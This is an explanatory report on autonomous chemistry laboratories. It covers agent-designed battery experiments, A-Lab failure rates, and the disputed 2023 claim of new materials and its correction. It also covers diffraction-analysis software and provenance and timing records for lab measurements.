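The Berkeley battery campaign divided the work in almost the opposite way to Toronto's. Its aim was to find lithium chloride compounds for solid-state batteries that have a crystal structure called spinel and conduct lithium ions well. Many of these compounds react with traces of moisture, so the robots worked inside a sealed glovebox filled with nitrogen. They weighed, mixed and heated the powders, then ground up the product.

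People took over for much of the measurement. They covered each sample with protective film and carried it to an X-ray diffractometer, which identifies crystals by how they scatter X-rays. They also helped measure conductivity, which involved pressing the powder into a pellet and measuring its thickness with a calliper. They cleaned the crucibles between experiments.

The campaign made 352 samples in 53 days at the end of 2025. Researchers designed the first 77 and another 12 later. Agents based on GPT-5 designed the other 263. One agent looked for anomalies in the results and proposed experiments to explain them, while the others looked for patterns and applied them to new compositions.

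Ordinary software screened each proposal before the robots started, using rules the researchers had written. It rejected compositions whose electrical charges didn't balance or that needed unavailable ingredients. It also limited the temperature, because evaporated chlorides can poison the glovebox's gas purification system. Another rule restricted the use of scandium chloride, which is expensive and was in short supply. With rules like the last two, a laboratory can protect equipment and scarce materials without relying on the agent's judgement.

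Another rule banned duplicate experiments. This saved time but prevented the agents from ordering a repeat of a promising sample under the same conditions. The laboratory measured each sample's conductivity twice, but both measurements used the same pellet, so they would not reveal a mistake in weighing the powders or a problem with the furnace.

Fei and colleagues counted a sample as successful if it conducted well and consisted mostly of spinel. The success rate rose from 1.33% (one sample) in the first 75 samples that the agents designed to 5.33% (four samples) in the last 75, which they describe as roughly a fourfold improvement. If the agents hadn't improved at all, at least four of the five successes would still fall in the later group about 18% of the time. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the agents learned something, although they may well have.

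None of the first 77 samples met the same criteria. The researchers had designed those samples partly to test the equipment and to give the agents varied data to start from, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents were better than people.

Early in the campaign, a sample containing scandium conducted poorly, and its X-ray pattern suggested that some of the ingredients hadn't reacted. The anomaly agent raised the temperature in steps from 450 °C to 550 °C. A closely related composition then conducted about three times as well and became one of the best in the campaign.

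In the second example, a compound containing yttrium and indium also conducted well, but 15% to 30% of the sample was an impurity of a type already known to conduct lithium ions quickly. The agents noticed the impurity and tried repeatedly to remove it, but they could not remove it and keep the high conductivity. Fei and colleagues conclude that the impurity was probably responsible for the high conductivity. The measurement may have been accurate, but it didn't support the claim that the spinel was a good conductor.

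The records also contain errors from the analysis. During the campaign, the team corrected the conductivity values of 13 samples, nearly 4% of the total. The agents use all the earlier results to plan new experiments, so any experiment they planned before a correction could have relied on a wrong value. After the campaign, researchers re-examined every X-ray pattern by hand and found that the software had identified the main materials correctly but had sometimes missed small amounts of impurities.

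The agents often attributed differences in conductivity to how the metal atoms were arranged in the crystal, but the laboratory had no instrument that could test this directly. Fei and colleagues want future systems to have more types of measurement, and agents that can report their confidence and defer to a person when unsure.

### Failure rates and what to count

The pairwise heating campaign is useful because the researchers fixed the list of experiments in advance, and the A-Lab had to attempt all 1,035 pairs. An agent that chooses its own experiments can avoid materials that cause problems for the robots, which would make the equipment look more reliable than it is.

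Walters and colleagues tested an old rule of thumb that a mixture of powders starts to react at about two-thirds of the melting point of whichever ingredient melts first. The robots weighed and mixed each pair, heated it for an hour at roughly that temperature, ground the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction. The robots could not recover 26 samples as powder, and the researchers excluded another nine because the diffraction analysis was poor, which left exactly 1,000.

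Of those 1,000 samples, 25.3% had formed a material containing both ingredients. The rate for the full set of 1,035 depends on the missing 35. It is 24.4% if none of them reacted and 27.8% if all of them did. This range is narrow because the A-Lab lost so few samples. If it had lost 350, the range would be too wide for the result to be of much use.

The missing samples are probably not typical of the rest. *The Precursor Genome* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), which describes the same dataset, gives liquid and clay-like products as examples of what the robots could not handle. A mixture that melts may be more likely to react, so leaving it out would tend to make the reaction rate look too low. The study of reaction temperatures makes this point in its discussion, where it attributes all 35 losses to samples that melted, fused or turned to glass, but its methods section attributes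 nine of them to poor analysis. The discrepancy matters to anyone who wants to improve the laboratory, because a better X-ray measurement would not help with a sample stuck to its crucible.

The same equipment can look more or less reliable depending on the denominator. Losing 26 of 1,035 samples is a failure rate of 2.5% per sample. If each sample needed ten robot operations, the rate per operation would be 0.25%. Someone deciding whether to trust the A-Lab with a rare sample needs the per-sample rate, while an engineer choosing which machine to repair needs the failures counted separately for each operation.

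The rate also depends on which materials people put into the machines. The researchers chose powders that were stable in air and safe to handle, and dropped six others because they absorbed moisture or raised safety concerns. They also had to grind some powders beforehand so the dispensers could handle them. A laboratory working with stickier or more reactive materials should expect more failures.

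Some problems don't show up in the sample count. The 1,035 samples required 1,351 X-ray scans. Researchers asked for a new scan when the signal was too weak, but the published record marks all 1,351 scans as valid, so readers can't tell from that label how many repeats were due to a fault. People also did much of the checking. Two experts independently scored the analysis of each scan, a third settled any disagreement, and a person redid the analysis by hand where the software got the materials wrong.

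Comparing the A-Lab's 2.5% failure rate with Toronto's 7% (two failed wells out of 28) does not show whether robots are more reliable than people. With so few wells, the true rate in Toronto could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 24%, while the A-Lab's range is much narrower, at roughly 1.6% to 3.7%. The failures are also different, since the Toronto samples probably went missing when people filtered them by hand.

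Large campaigns also reveal failures that acceptance tests miss. Before collecting data, the A-Lab team put each sample-handling device through at least 25 test cycles. A device that completed 25 cycles without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 11%, at the 95% confidence level.

### Accidents and near misses

A campaign that loses few samples isn't necessarily safe for the people nearby. Serious accidents should be much rarer than lost samples, so these campaigns are too small to measure how often they happen. Even if none of the 1,387 samples in the two Berkeley campaigns caused an injury, the true rate could still be as high as one in about 460 samples. At that rate, a laboratory making 1,000 samples a year would have about two injuries annually.

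A paper that doesn't mention an accident is also weak evidence that none occurred. Researchers write these papers to report their chemistry, and they might not mention a small spill or a robot arm that stopped just in time. For example, the record format in *The Precursor Genome* has a field for samples that the robots couldn't handle, but none for injuries, spills or near misses.

Even with better records, the number of samples would be a poor basis for comparing safety. A robot moving powder inside a sealed glovebox puts nobody at risk for most of the day. The danger is greater when a person reaches in to fix something, operates the press or cleans a crucible. A laboratory would learn more by recording the hours people spend near the equipment, how often they have to intervene and how often an interlock stops something dangerous.

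Interpreting a safety record also requires knowing whether the agent could have caused an accident. In Toronto, the agent could only request 0.2-microlitre injections from finished reactions. A perfect safety record there would reflect how little the agent was allowed to do, and would be almost no evidence of what might happen if it controlled the pumps and heaters.

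## The A-Lab case: how reanalysis changed a published result

The A-Lab, which later ran the pairwise heating campaign, became well known in November 2023, when *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that it had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 in 17 days. Outside chemists soon disputed this, and the researchers corrected the paper in 2026. The dispute was about whether the X-ray measurements supported the claim and had little to do with the robots, so the weak point was what Xu and colleagues call evidential closure.

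### Choosing the targets and making the powders

The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures. The researchers looked for compounds that were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a large catalogue of known structures, and that were calculated to be stable or within 10 millielectronvolts per atom of stability. A compound is stable in this sense if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy.

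The researchers left out radioactive, toxic and very rare elements. They also dropped any composition that appeared in a standard handbook or in a dataset of recipes from more than 24,000 papers. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 were expected to be stable in air. From those, they chose 58 whose ingredients were readily available.

This search could turn up known materials in a slightly different form, because the Materials Project lists only ordered structures, in which each kind of atom has its own set of positions. In many real crystals, two metals share the same positions at random. MgTi₂NiO₆ seemed to be missing from the ICSD, for example, but the database contains Ni₀.₅Mg₀.₅TiO₃, which has the same elements in the same proportions, with the magnesium and nickel disordered.

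For each target, one program proposed up to five recipes based on procedures for similar materials in a collection of 33,343 published procedures. Another program chose the temperature. If no recipe gave a product containing more than half target material, an optimiser proposed new recipes using calculated reaction energies and the reactions the A-Lab had already observed.

Robots weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol, dried the mixture and heated it for four hours. They then ground the product, flattened it on a holder and put it in an X-ray diffractometer for an eight-minute scan. The machinery was fairly reliable. In the supplement to the corrected paper, Szymanski and colleagues report an average fault rate of about 3.9% over 2,455 samples and 18 months, with about 0.5% of samples lost to broken crucibles.

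The optimiser also helped in some cases. Early recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉ produced two intermediate compounds that would release almost no energy by reacting further, so the reaction stalled. The optimiser found ingredients that avoided these intermediates, and 75% of the resulting product was the target compound. This is the only compound for which the critics later found no significant problem.

### Reading a powder pattern

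Atoms in a crystal form regularly spaced layers. X-rays scattered by successive layers reinforce each other only at certain angles, which depend on the spacing. A powder contains tiny crystals in every orientation, so a detector that sweeps through the angles records a row of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit, and their heights depend on which atoms the unit contains and where they are. If the powder is a mixture, the peaks of all its components overlap in one pattern.

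Rietveld refinement tests a proposed structure against the whole pattern. Software calculates the pattern the structure should produce, then adjusts quantities such as the size of the repeating unit, the width of the peaks and the share of each component until the calculated curve is as close as possible to the measured one. The weighted profile residual, Rwp, measures the remaining mismatch. A low Rwp means the proposed structure could have produced the pattern, but another structure might fit just as well.

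The A-Lab first used a neural network, trained on simulated patterns, to propose which compounds were present. The researchers ran the network 100 times, each time switching off a random half of the connections in some of its layers, and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of confidence. A second program then did the refinement. The A-Lab kept trying new recipes until the target made up more than half of the sample or it ran out of recipes.

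The researchers trained the refinement program by rewarding it for lowering Rwp in as few steps as possible. They trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of a single compound, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. The training did not reward the program for checking whether a known material would fit equally well.

Researchers also took part in the analysis. They analysed the pattern by hand if the automated refinement fitted poorly, and replaced the predicted structure with a disordered version if they suspected that two metals were sharing positions.

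A false success would be hard to catch with this procedure. Once the software reported that a sample was mostly target, the A-Lab stopped working on that target, so no later experiment would expose the mistake.

### Why a good fit may not show order

In a crystal with equal numbers of metals A and B on two alternating sites, the metals scatter X-rays with strengths fA and fB. At some angles, the waves from the two sites arrive in step and add up, producing a peak with intensity proportional to (fA + fB)². At other angles, they arrive exactly out of step and partly cancel, leaving a peak with intensity proportional to (fA − fB)².

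If the two metals instead share both sites at random, each site scatters with an average strength of (fA + fB)/2. Waves that arrive in step still add up to fA + fB, so those peaks stay the same, but waves that arrive out of step cancel completely. The ordered and disordered crystals therefore have the same strong peaks, and only the ordered one also has the peaks proportional to (fA − fB)².

An atom's scattering strength is roughly proportional to its number of electrons, and therefore to its atomic number. Manganese has atomic number 25 and iron has 26, so the ratio of an ordering peak to a shared peak is (26 − 25)² to (26 + 25)², or 1 to 2,601. If a shared peak rose 10,000 counts above the background, the ordering peak would add about four counts. On a background of 100 counts, random variation of about ten counts would hide the ordering peak.

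The same estimate for other pairs of metals shows how much depends on the elements:

| Metals | Atomic numbers | Ordering peak : shared peak | A-Lab target with this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium and nickel | 12 and 28 | 1 : 6 | Mg₃NiO₄ |
| Chromium and iron | 24 and 26 | 1 : 625 | Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ |
| Manganese and iron | 25 and 26 | 1 : 2,601 | NaMnFe(PO₄)₂ |
| Tin and antimony | 50 and 51 | 1 : 10,201 | Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ |

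These ratios are only rough estimates. The calculation ignores that scattering strength falls as the angle increases and depends on an atom's charge as well as its atomic number. A manganese ion with a charge of 2+ and an iron ion with a charge of 3+ both have 23 electrons, so their ordering peak would be even weaker than estimated. The calculation also ignores oxygen and any other atoms, which usually change the shared peaks. These atoms may also shift slightly when the metals order, which would strengthen the ordering peaks.

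The proportions of the metals also affect the ratio. Mg₃NiO₄ has three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom, which changes the ratio from 1:6 to about 1:16. Finally, the model assumes perfect order. If a quarter of the atoms in the two-metal crystal are on the wrong sites, the ordering peak falls to a quarter of its full strength.

### The critique

Within days of publication, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised technical objections on X, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. He then helped write *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which concludes that the A-Lab discovered no new materials. It covers 43 compounds, the original 41 plus two that the Berkeley researchers made afterwards with manual regrinding or a hotter furnace.

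By the A-Lab's own analysis, seven of the 43 samples were less than half target. Among the other 36, Leeman and colleagues found four kinds of problem:

| Problem | Samples affected |
|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to support any conclusion | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| The prediction is for an ordered structure, but there is no evidence of order and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
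| The compound is correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

Of the 36 samples, 35 had at least one problem, and some had several. The most common problem was a lack of evidence that the material was ordered, which is the basis for the finding that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials.

For some of those 24 samples, the pattern is good evidence against order. If Mg₃NiO₄ had the predicted structure, magnesium and nickel scatter differently enough that a peak would be visible near 21°, but the measured pattern has no such peak. The repeating unit measured 4.203 ångströms, about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide (4.214) to nickel oxide (4.172), as expected if nickel had randomly replaced a quarter of the magnesium in magnesium oxide. The sample therefore seems to have had the right composition, but it was a kind of mixed oxide that chemists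 have studied for many years.

For other compounds, the diffraction pattern can't show whether the atoms are ordered. Ordering the magnesium and nickel in MgTi₂NiO₆ creates no new peaks, and Leeman and colleagues calculate that it barely changes the heights of the existing ones. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the main sign of order would be a peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

Some of the disagreements were about what the sample contained. The A-Lab's fit for Ba₂ZrSnO₆ left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues could account for all the obvious peaks with 44% BaSnO₃, 21% BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃ and leftover starting materials. BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃ is the known disordered version of the target. If this fit is right, even that version made up only about a fifth of the sample, far below the A-Lab's threshold of half.

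A person looking at the graph would probably notice unexplained peaks. Rwp is a poor substitute for this visual check, because a missing peak can raise the mismatch as much as a slightly wrong peak shape. A missing peak may mean that the whole structure is wrong, while a wrong peak shape is often a minor technical flaw.

More generally, Leeman and colleagues think anyone who claims to have discovered a new material has to show that it explains the data better than known materials do. To see why, suppose that before the measurement a known disordered material is nine times as likely as a new ordered one. If both would produce the same pattern, the odds are still nine to one after the measurement, however good the fit is.

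The critique has weaknesses too. Leeman and colleagues worked from published graphs instead of the raw data, didn't refit all 43 patterns, and don't claim that their own fits are definitive. If the ordering peaks are too weak to see, a material could still be ordered even though the A-Lab hadn't proved it. For KNaTi₂(PO₅)₂, the supplement to the corrected paper cites a 1991 study that found the sodium and potassium mostly or completely ordered. Leeman and colleagues may therefore have been wrong to call that material disordered, although it still wasn't new.

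According to the reanalysis, the A-Lab probably made three of its 58 targets (5%) as predicted. Other researchers had reported all three between 2021 and 2023. Google DeepMind, whose calculations helped select the targets, used a 2021 copy of the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), so these compounds count as correct predictions even though they weren't discoveries.

### The reply and the correction

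According to Leeman and colleagues, the Berkeley group at first conceded that the A-Lab fell short of human standards, but defended it as "a rapid way to prove that a substance can be made". The group also said the materials were new to the A-Lab. Leeman and colleagues rejected both points, arguing that the data didn't prove the A-Lab had made the predicted substances, and that readers wouldn't understand "novel materials" in a title to mean "new to the A-Lab".

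In 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, acknowledging that readers could misinterpret their claims of novelty. They had meant that the materials were "new to the prediction platform", not necessarily new to science. They also removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because they had mistakenly included it in the training data. They reanalysed the patterns of the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. Reviewers for *Nature* assessed the reanalysis.

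The paper now has a different title, and its totals have changed throughout, as a comparison with Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, shows:

| | Original version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive | None listed | 4 |
| Not made | 17 | 17 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |
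| Recipes tested | 355 | 353 |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% | 30% |
| Success rate with two more targets made by hand | 74% | 67% |
| The same, without three targets whose calculations look doubtful | 78% | 70% |

Removing Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ reduces the successes from 41 to 40 and the targets from 58 to 57. Moving the four inconclusive compounds to their own category leaves 36 successes, a rate of 63%. If all four compounds were present, the rate would be 70%.

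The number 36 also appears in the critique, but by coincidence. Leeman and colleagues counted the samples that the A-Lab originally rated as more than half target, including the two that people made by hand. The correction excludes those two and counts the targets whose presence the manual reanalysis confirmed. At most 33 of the correction's 36 targets can have had a rating above one half, so at least three were minor components in the A-Lab's original analysis. Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that many of the samples contain prominent by-products.

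### What the correction settles and what it leaves open

The correction largely settles the argument about novelty in the critics' favour. The original paper stated that, to the researchers' knowledge, 52 of the 58 targets had not been reported before. The corrected version states that many of them have earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions, and the supplement lists these reports.

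The reanalysis also partly answers the complaint that nobody had considered other explanations. The researchers looked for known compounds that could account for the target's peaks and compared the quality of the fits. They confirmed a success only if they couldn't fit the pattern satisfactorily without the target, which is a much better test than a low Rwp.

But the test doesn't settle whether a product is ordered, because the corrected paper counts either an ordered or a partially disordered version of the target as a success. By that definition, a known disordered compound can count as the target rather than as a rival explanation for the pattern. For example, the Berkeley researchers count Mg₃NiO₄ as one of the two extra targets made by hand, while the critics call it a known mixed oxide, and the two descriptions are compatible.

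Much of the gap between success rates of 63% and 5% comes from this difference in definitions. The Berkeley definition is reasonable for finding out whether a recipe gives a certain composition with a certain basic structure. It is less suitable for testing the predictions, because the calculations were for ordered structures. Leeman and colleagues point out that disorder can also change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties.

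The reanalysis used the original scans, so it can't reveal anything they didn't record, such as a peak below 10°. It checks the software's interpretation but isn't independent confirmation. For one target, Ba₆Na₂Ta₂V₂O₁₇, Leeman and colleagues cite another group that determined the structure and found the atoms arranged differently than predicted.

Two measurements other than X-ray diffraction would be especially useful. Measuring which elements are present in individual grains could show whether, for example, calcium and nickel are in the same compound or in two separate ones. This wouldn't show whether the metals are ordered, but neutron diffraction might, because how strongly an atom scatters neutrons doesn't depend on how many electrons it has.

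The figure of 36 out of 40 measures only whether the target was present in samples the A-Lab had reported as successes. It doesn't measure whether the A-Lab's software found every other component or got the amounts right, so it shouldn't be treated as the software's accuracy. Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that the software may not identify mixtures conclusively.

Corrections also take time to spread. The version in PubMed Central, a public archive of papers, has the corrected text, but its short summary still gives the A-Lab's result as 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

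### Comparing several explanations with Dara

Several of the same researchers have since built software that looks for competing explanations from the start. The program, described in *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025), searches for every combination of known compounds that fits a pattern well and reports all of them instead of only the best.

Dara starts with a list of known structures that contain only the elements that could be in the sample. It removes duplicates and structures that calculations suggest are very unstable. Next, it gives each candidate a quick score:

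(matched + wrong height − 0.1 × missing − 0.5 × extra) ÷ total

Each term is a sum of peak intensities. "Missing" peaks are in the measurement but not in the candidate's pattern, and "extra" peaks are the reverse. Suppose the measured peaks have a total intensity of 100, and a candidate explains 60, leaves 40 unexplained and predicts 10 that isn't there. Its score is (60 − 4 − 5) ÷ 100, or 0.51. Penalising extra peaks more heavily makes sense because another compound in the mixture could explain a missing peak but not remove an extra one.

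Dara runs a full Rietveld refinement on the promising candidates. It then tries adding a second compound to each, then a third, up to five by default, and stops when another compound no longer improves the fit enough. Dara groups compounds with nearly identical patterns and continues the search with one from each group, favoring a compound that fits well with little adjustment to the size of its repeating unit. It lists the others in the results.

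The researchers first tested Dara on 20 mixtures of commercial powders, so they knew what was in each sample. With eight-minute scans, Dara identified all 20 correctly, and Jade, a widely used commercial program, identified 18. With two-minute scans, Dara identified 18 and Jade 16. A perfect score on 20 samples is compatible with an error rate of up to 14% at the 95% confidence level.

The second test used 20 reaction products from the A-Lab, which is closer to real use. A human expert accounted for all the peaks in 16 patterns, Dara in 15 and Jade in 7. These results are harder to interpret because nobody knew for certain what the samples contained, and an analysis can account for every peak but still name the wrong compounds. The expert also used Dara's suggestions, so the comparison doesn't show how well a person would do alone.

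Several explanations can fit the same diffraction pattern very well. For one sample containing lithium, sodium, aluminium, silicon, cobalt and oxygen, Dara found four explanations with Rwp values between 2.20% and 2.33%. They agreed on the two main components but proposed four different kinds of compound for the third. The four candidates for the third component all had a strong peak near 36.5°, and their other peaks overlapped too much with those of the main components to tell the candidates apart. Fei and colleagues suggest measuring the composition in such cases.

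Dara could have flagged many of the A-Lab's doubtful cases, provided that its list included both the predicted structure and the known disordered one. But it would often put the two in the same group, with only one as the representative, so a laboratory that acted on the top result alone could repeat the mistake. This matters more as laboratories let software decide the next step. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026) reports that the A-Lab now has an AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next experiments. The agent would need the whole list of explanations and a way to request another measurement when the list is too long.

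### What people still catch

Some of Dara's mistakes are obvious to a chemist. For example, it can propose metallic lithium or sodium in a powder because these metals have simple patterns that easily match a few peaks. Both react quickly in air, so a sample measured in the open is very unlikely to contain them. Dara has no information about how the sample was made, and Fei and colleagues suggest adding it, perhaps with the help of a language model.

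Unlike the human expert, Dara chose the wrong crystal form of yttrium oxide in the reaction-product test and left a clear peak near 20° unexplained. The quick matching step treated the peak as accounted for because another compound in the sample has a small peak at the same angle.

Knowing the ingredients can also narrow down an ambiguous result. Dara found two manganese–chromium oxides that fitted another sample almost equally well. The sample's measured repeating unit was between theirs in size, which suggested an intermediate composition with equal amounts of manganese and chromium, the same proportions as in the starting mixture.

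Leeman and colleagues warn that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if people have to analyse every sample. Dara reduces that work. By July 2025 it had processed 2,453 patterns, typically in about a minute and a half each. Yet in the later pairwise heating campaign, people still scored the analysis of every scan. A laboratory could save some of that effort by having people check mainly the patterns with several good explanations and any result it plans to announce as new.

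Patterns with no good explanation need attention too. Neither Dara nor the human expert could identify four of the 20 reaction products, possibly because they contained structures that aren't in any database. A new material could also produce peaks that no known compound explains. Dara can't identify it unless someone adds a predicted structure to the list, so a person or another program has to work out what the unexplained peaks are.

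## Records that trace a result back to a sample and an instrument

Researchers could reanalyse the A-Lab's disputed diffraction results only because the laboratory had kept its scans. A scan doesn't show how much powder the robots weighed out or who changed an analysis, so disputes about those would need other records.

### The record of one measurement

Suppose a self-driving laboratory wants to know the concentration of dye in a well. It uses liquid chromatography with a detector that measures how much light the dye absorbs, and dilutes the sample first so that the signal stays within the detector's range. A complete record could look like this, with invented values:

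| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sample identity | S-412, from well C5 of plate 31 |
| Sample history | Filled on 3 March from p-toluidine stock B-7; diluted on 4 March to make S-412-D |
| Proposed command | Dilute S-412 fivefold and measure the dye |
| Dispatched command | Add 20 µL of S-412 to 80 µL of solvent; inject by method M-3 |
| Device response | Balance readings equivalent to 16 µL of sample and 80 µL of solvent; injection completed |
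| Raw file | run-881, with its hash |
| Calibration | C-07, from reference solution R-19: 4,000 units of peak area per mmol/L |
| Processing version | Peak-analysis software 2.4 |
| Model version | The agent's model, settings and prompt |
| Human changes | On 5 March, chemist J.L. redrew the baseline under the peak because of a sloping background; area changed from 1,060 to 1,000 |
| Uncertainty | ±8%, at about 95% confidence |
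| Final claim | Well C5 contained 1.50 ± 0.12 mmol/L of dye |

The hash is a short code that software computes from a file's contents. If anyone changes the file, the code no longer matches.

A reader can recalculate the claim from the other entries. A peak area of 1,000 corresponds to 0.25 mmol/L in the diluted sample. The dispenser mixed 16 microlitres of sample with 80 microlitres of solvent, a sixfold dilution, so the concentration in the well was 1.50 mmol/L.

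Without the device response, a reader could not tell how much the dispenser had diluted the sample. They would have to assume that it delivered the commanded 20 microlitres, and would calculate a concentration of 1.25 mmol/L.

The calibration entry lets the laboratory identify which results depend on a faulty reference. Suppose the supplier of R-19 announces a month later that the solution contained 0.90 mmol/L of dye instead of the 1.00 on the label. The laboratory can then find every result that used C-07 and reduce it by 10%. Without the entry, it may have to repeat a month of measurements, if it still has the samples.

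If the record left out the chemist's change, nobody could tell whether the figure came from the software or the chemist. The original area of 1,060 gives 1.59 mmol/L. The difference is within the uncertainty, but small changes can add up to a false trend if a chemist mostly redraws baselines for wells whose results contradict a theory. Recording each change lets a colleague review all the redrawn baselines together.

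Keeping both the proposed and the dispatched command is worthwhile because errors can arise between them. For example, some people read "dilute fivefold" as adding five parts solvent to one part sample, which is a sixfold dilution. Comparing the two entries would reveal this mistake.

Existing systems record parts of this well. The Toronto system keeps raw files, measurements, analyses and successive versions of the plan in one database, and conversations and tool calls in another. Together they give an ordered list of each call, its arguments and its result. Liu and colleagues still want to build a single log that also covers sample preparation and human interventions. Such a log might have helped explain the odd permanganate result, because the current one mostly covers what happened after people had filled the wells.

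The A-Lab keeps stronger records of the physical work. In *The Precursor Genome*, Walters and colleagues give the target and actual mass of each powder, the mass recovered after heating, and furnace temperatures at intervals of about a minute. A person's analysis takes precedence over the software's, but the record keeps both, along with the reviewer's identifier and every score reviewers gave. The team calibrated its balances periodically, but the sample fields it describes don't include a calibration identifier, so no one could tell from those fields alone which samples a bad calibration had affected.

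### Entities, activities and agents

Different laboratories would probably organise the dye record differently, which makes it hard for software to follow a result from one laboratory to another. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general model for such histories. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes them with three kinds of thing:

| Kind | Meaning | In the dye measurement |
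|---|---|---|
| Entity | A physical, digital or conceptual thing | The sample, the diluted sample, the raw file, the claim |
| Activity | Something that happens over time and uses or produces entities | The dilution, the injection, the peak analysis |
| Agent | Something with some responsibility for an activity or entity | The chemist, the laboratory, the AI system |

Standard relations connect them. The injection *used* the diluted sample, the raw file *was generated by* the injection, and the injection *was associated with* the AI system. Software can follow these links backwards from the claim to the stock bottle, or forwards from a contaminated bottle to every affected claim.

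"Agent" has a broader meaning here than in the rest of the field. The documentation for prov, a Python library for these records, lists people and organisations as examples of agents. Software can also be an agent, so a record can satisfy the model without naming any person who could explain the result.

The 2013 model has no specific terms for prompts or language models, so *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It treats each call to a language model as an activity that uses a prompt and a particular model and generates a response. It links the response to the tool that relied on it and to the rest of the workflow. A researcher could follow these links to find what data led to a decision, or which later results a wrong answer affected.

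The test case was a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics simulation predicts the effects of several possible settings, and an agent based on GPT-4o chooses among them. Each choice influences the next, and a print can have thousands of layers, so the source of an error would be hard to find without this kind of record. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

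The software also recorded less than the design allows. It saved the prompt, the response, and the language model's name and settings, but only an identifier and a name for the agent. If someone changed one of the agent's tools halfway through a print, these entries might not show the change. The design can store tool versions, which a laboratory would want to record.

Zhang and colleagues describe SiLA 2 (Standardization in Lab Automation) as a common standard for presenting an instrument's capabilities to software. Each capability is a "Feature" that can include commands, such as starting an injection, and properties, such as the current temperature. Software can discover the Features, send commands and subscribe to changes in a property. For the dye record, this would make it easier to collect device responses from a balance and a chromatograph made by different companies.

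RO-Crate (Research Object Crate) packages research files with a structured description. A laboratory could put the raw file, the calibration, the analysis script and the claim in one package, so another laboratory would receive all of them and know what each one is.

Adopting these standards takes work because, according to Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia, many instruments lack a well-developed description of their data, and converting the output of older equipment to a common format is labour-intensive. A record can also meet all three standards and still contain a wrong concentration.

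PROV-CONSTRAINTS, a companion to the W3C model, adds rules about the order of events. A record breaks these rules if, for example, it shows a sample being used before it existed. An inaccurate clock may cause such an error.

### When instrument clocks disagree

Suppose a pump adds oxidant to a vessel, and a thermometer detects a sudden rise in temperature. If the pump started first, the oxidant may have caused the rise. If the temperature rose first, something else must have started it. The thermometer's clock is right, the pump's clock is six seconds fast, and the pump sends its messages in batches:

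| | Temperature rises | Pump starts |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the device's own clock | 14:00:05 | 14:00:07 |
| Arrival of the message at the server | 14:00:06 | 14:00:12 |
| Corrected time | 14:00:05 | 14:00:01 |

The pump started four seconds before the temperature rose, as shown by subtracting six seconds from the pump's recorded time. The devices' own clocks and the order of arrival both wrongly suggest that the temperature rose first.

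The correction is itself uncertain. If the laboratory knows the pump clock's error only to within five seconds, it can't tell which event came first. Clocks also drift. If the pump's clock starts six seconds fast and gains half a second a day, it will be nine and a half seconds fast after a week, and a six-second correction will be three and a half seconds short.

To deal with this, Zhang and colleagues propose an event record for OpenSDL, the laboratory software on which they want to build their execution gate. Each event would include the time on the device's clock and the time on a monotonic clock in the control software. A monotonic clock only counts forward, whereas an ordinary computer clock can jump backwards when it synchronises with a time server. The record would also include the measured offset and drift between clocks.

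Each event would also list its causal parents, the earlier events that led to it. For the dilution, the agent's proposal would be the parent of the gate's decision, which would be the parent of the dispatched command. The dispenser's acknowledgement and the completed step would follow. If a step depends on two earlier events, such as filling a vial and freeing an instrument, it would list both. These links would preserve the order of a command and its result even if the recorded times are wrong.

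The software would have to save the proposal and the gate's decision before it could send a command. If it then crashed, laboratory staff could still see what the pump might have done and why. The software would not record actions that bypass it, such as someone pressing a button on the pump.

In the heating example, causal parents can show which command started the pump, but not what warmed the vessel. Even if the events are recorded in the correct order, a nearby heater could have come on at the same moment as the pump. A chemist could check by running the pump again with plain solvent instead of oxidant.

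OpenSDL doesn't record most of this yet. Its current database stores the time it received each message, so it would place the temperature rise before the pump. Zhang and colleagues also plan to replay recorded experiments in three ways: running only the checks, sending the commands to a simulation, and repeating human-approved operations on real equipment. A replay could reveal a missing event, but a simulation wouldn't reproduce a contaminated sample unless someone had included the contamination.

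### From a reading to a recognised unit

A file's history shows where a number came from, but the number also needs to be linked to a recognised unit. A measurement result is metrologically traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations links it to a reference. Each calibration adds to the uncertainty.

The detector's readings for the dye depend on reference solution R-19, which contains a weighed amount of dye of known purity dissolved in a flask of known volume. The balance is calibrated with weights that are traceable to the kilogram through a national measurement institute. If nobody knows the purity of the dye, the readings cannot be traced to the kilogram, however carefully the laboratory has tracked its files.

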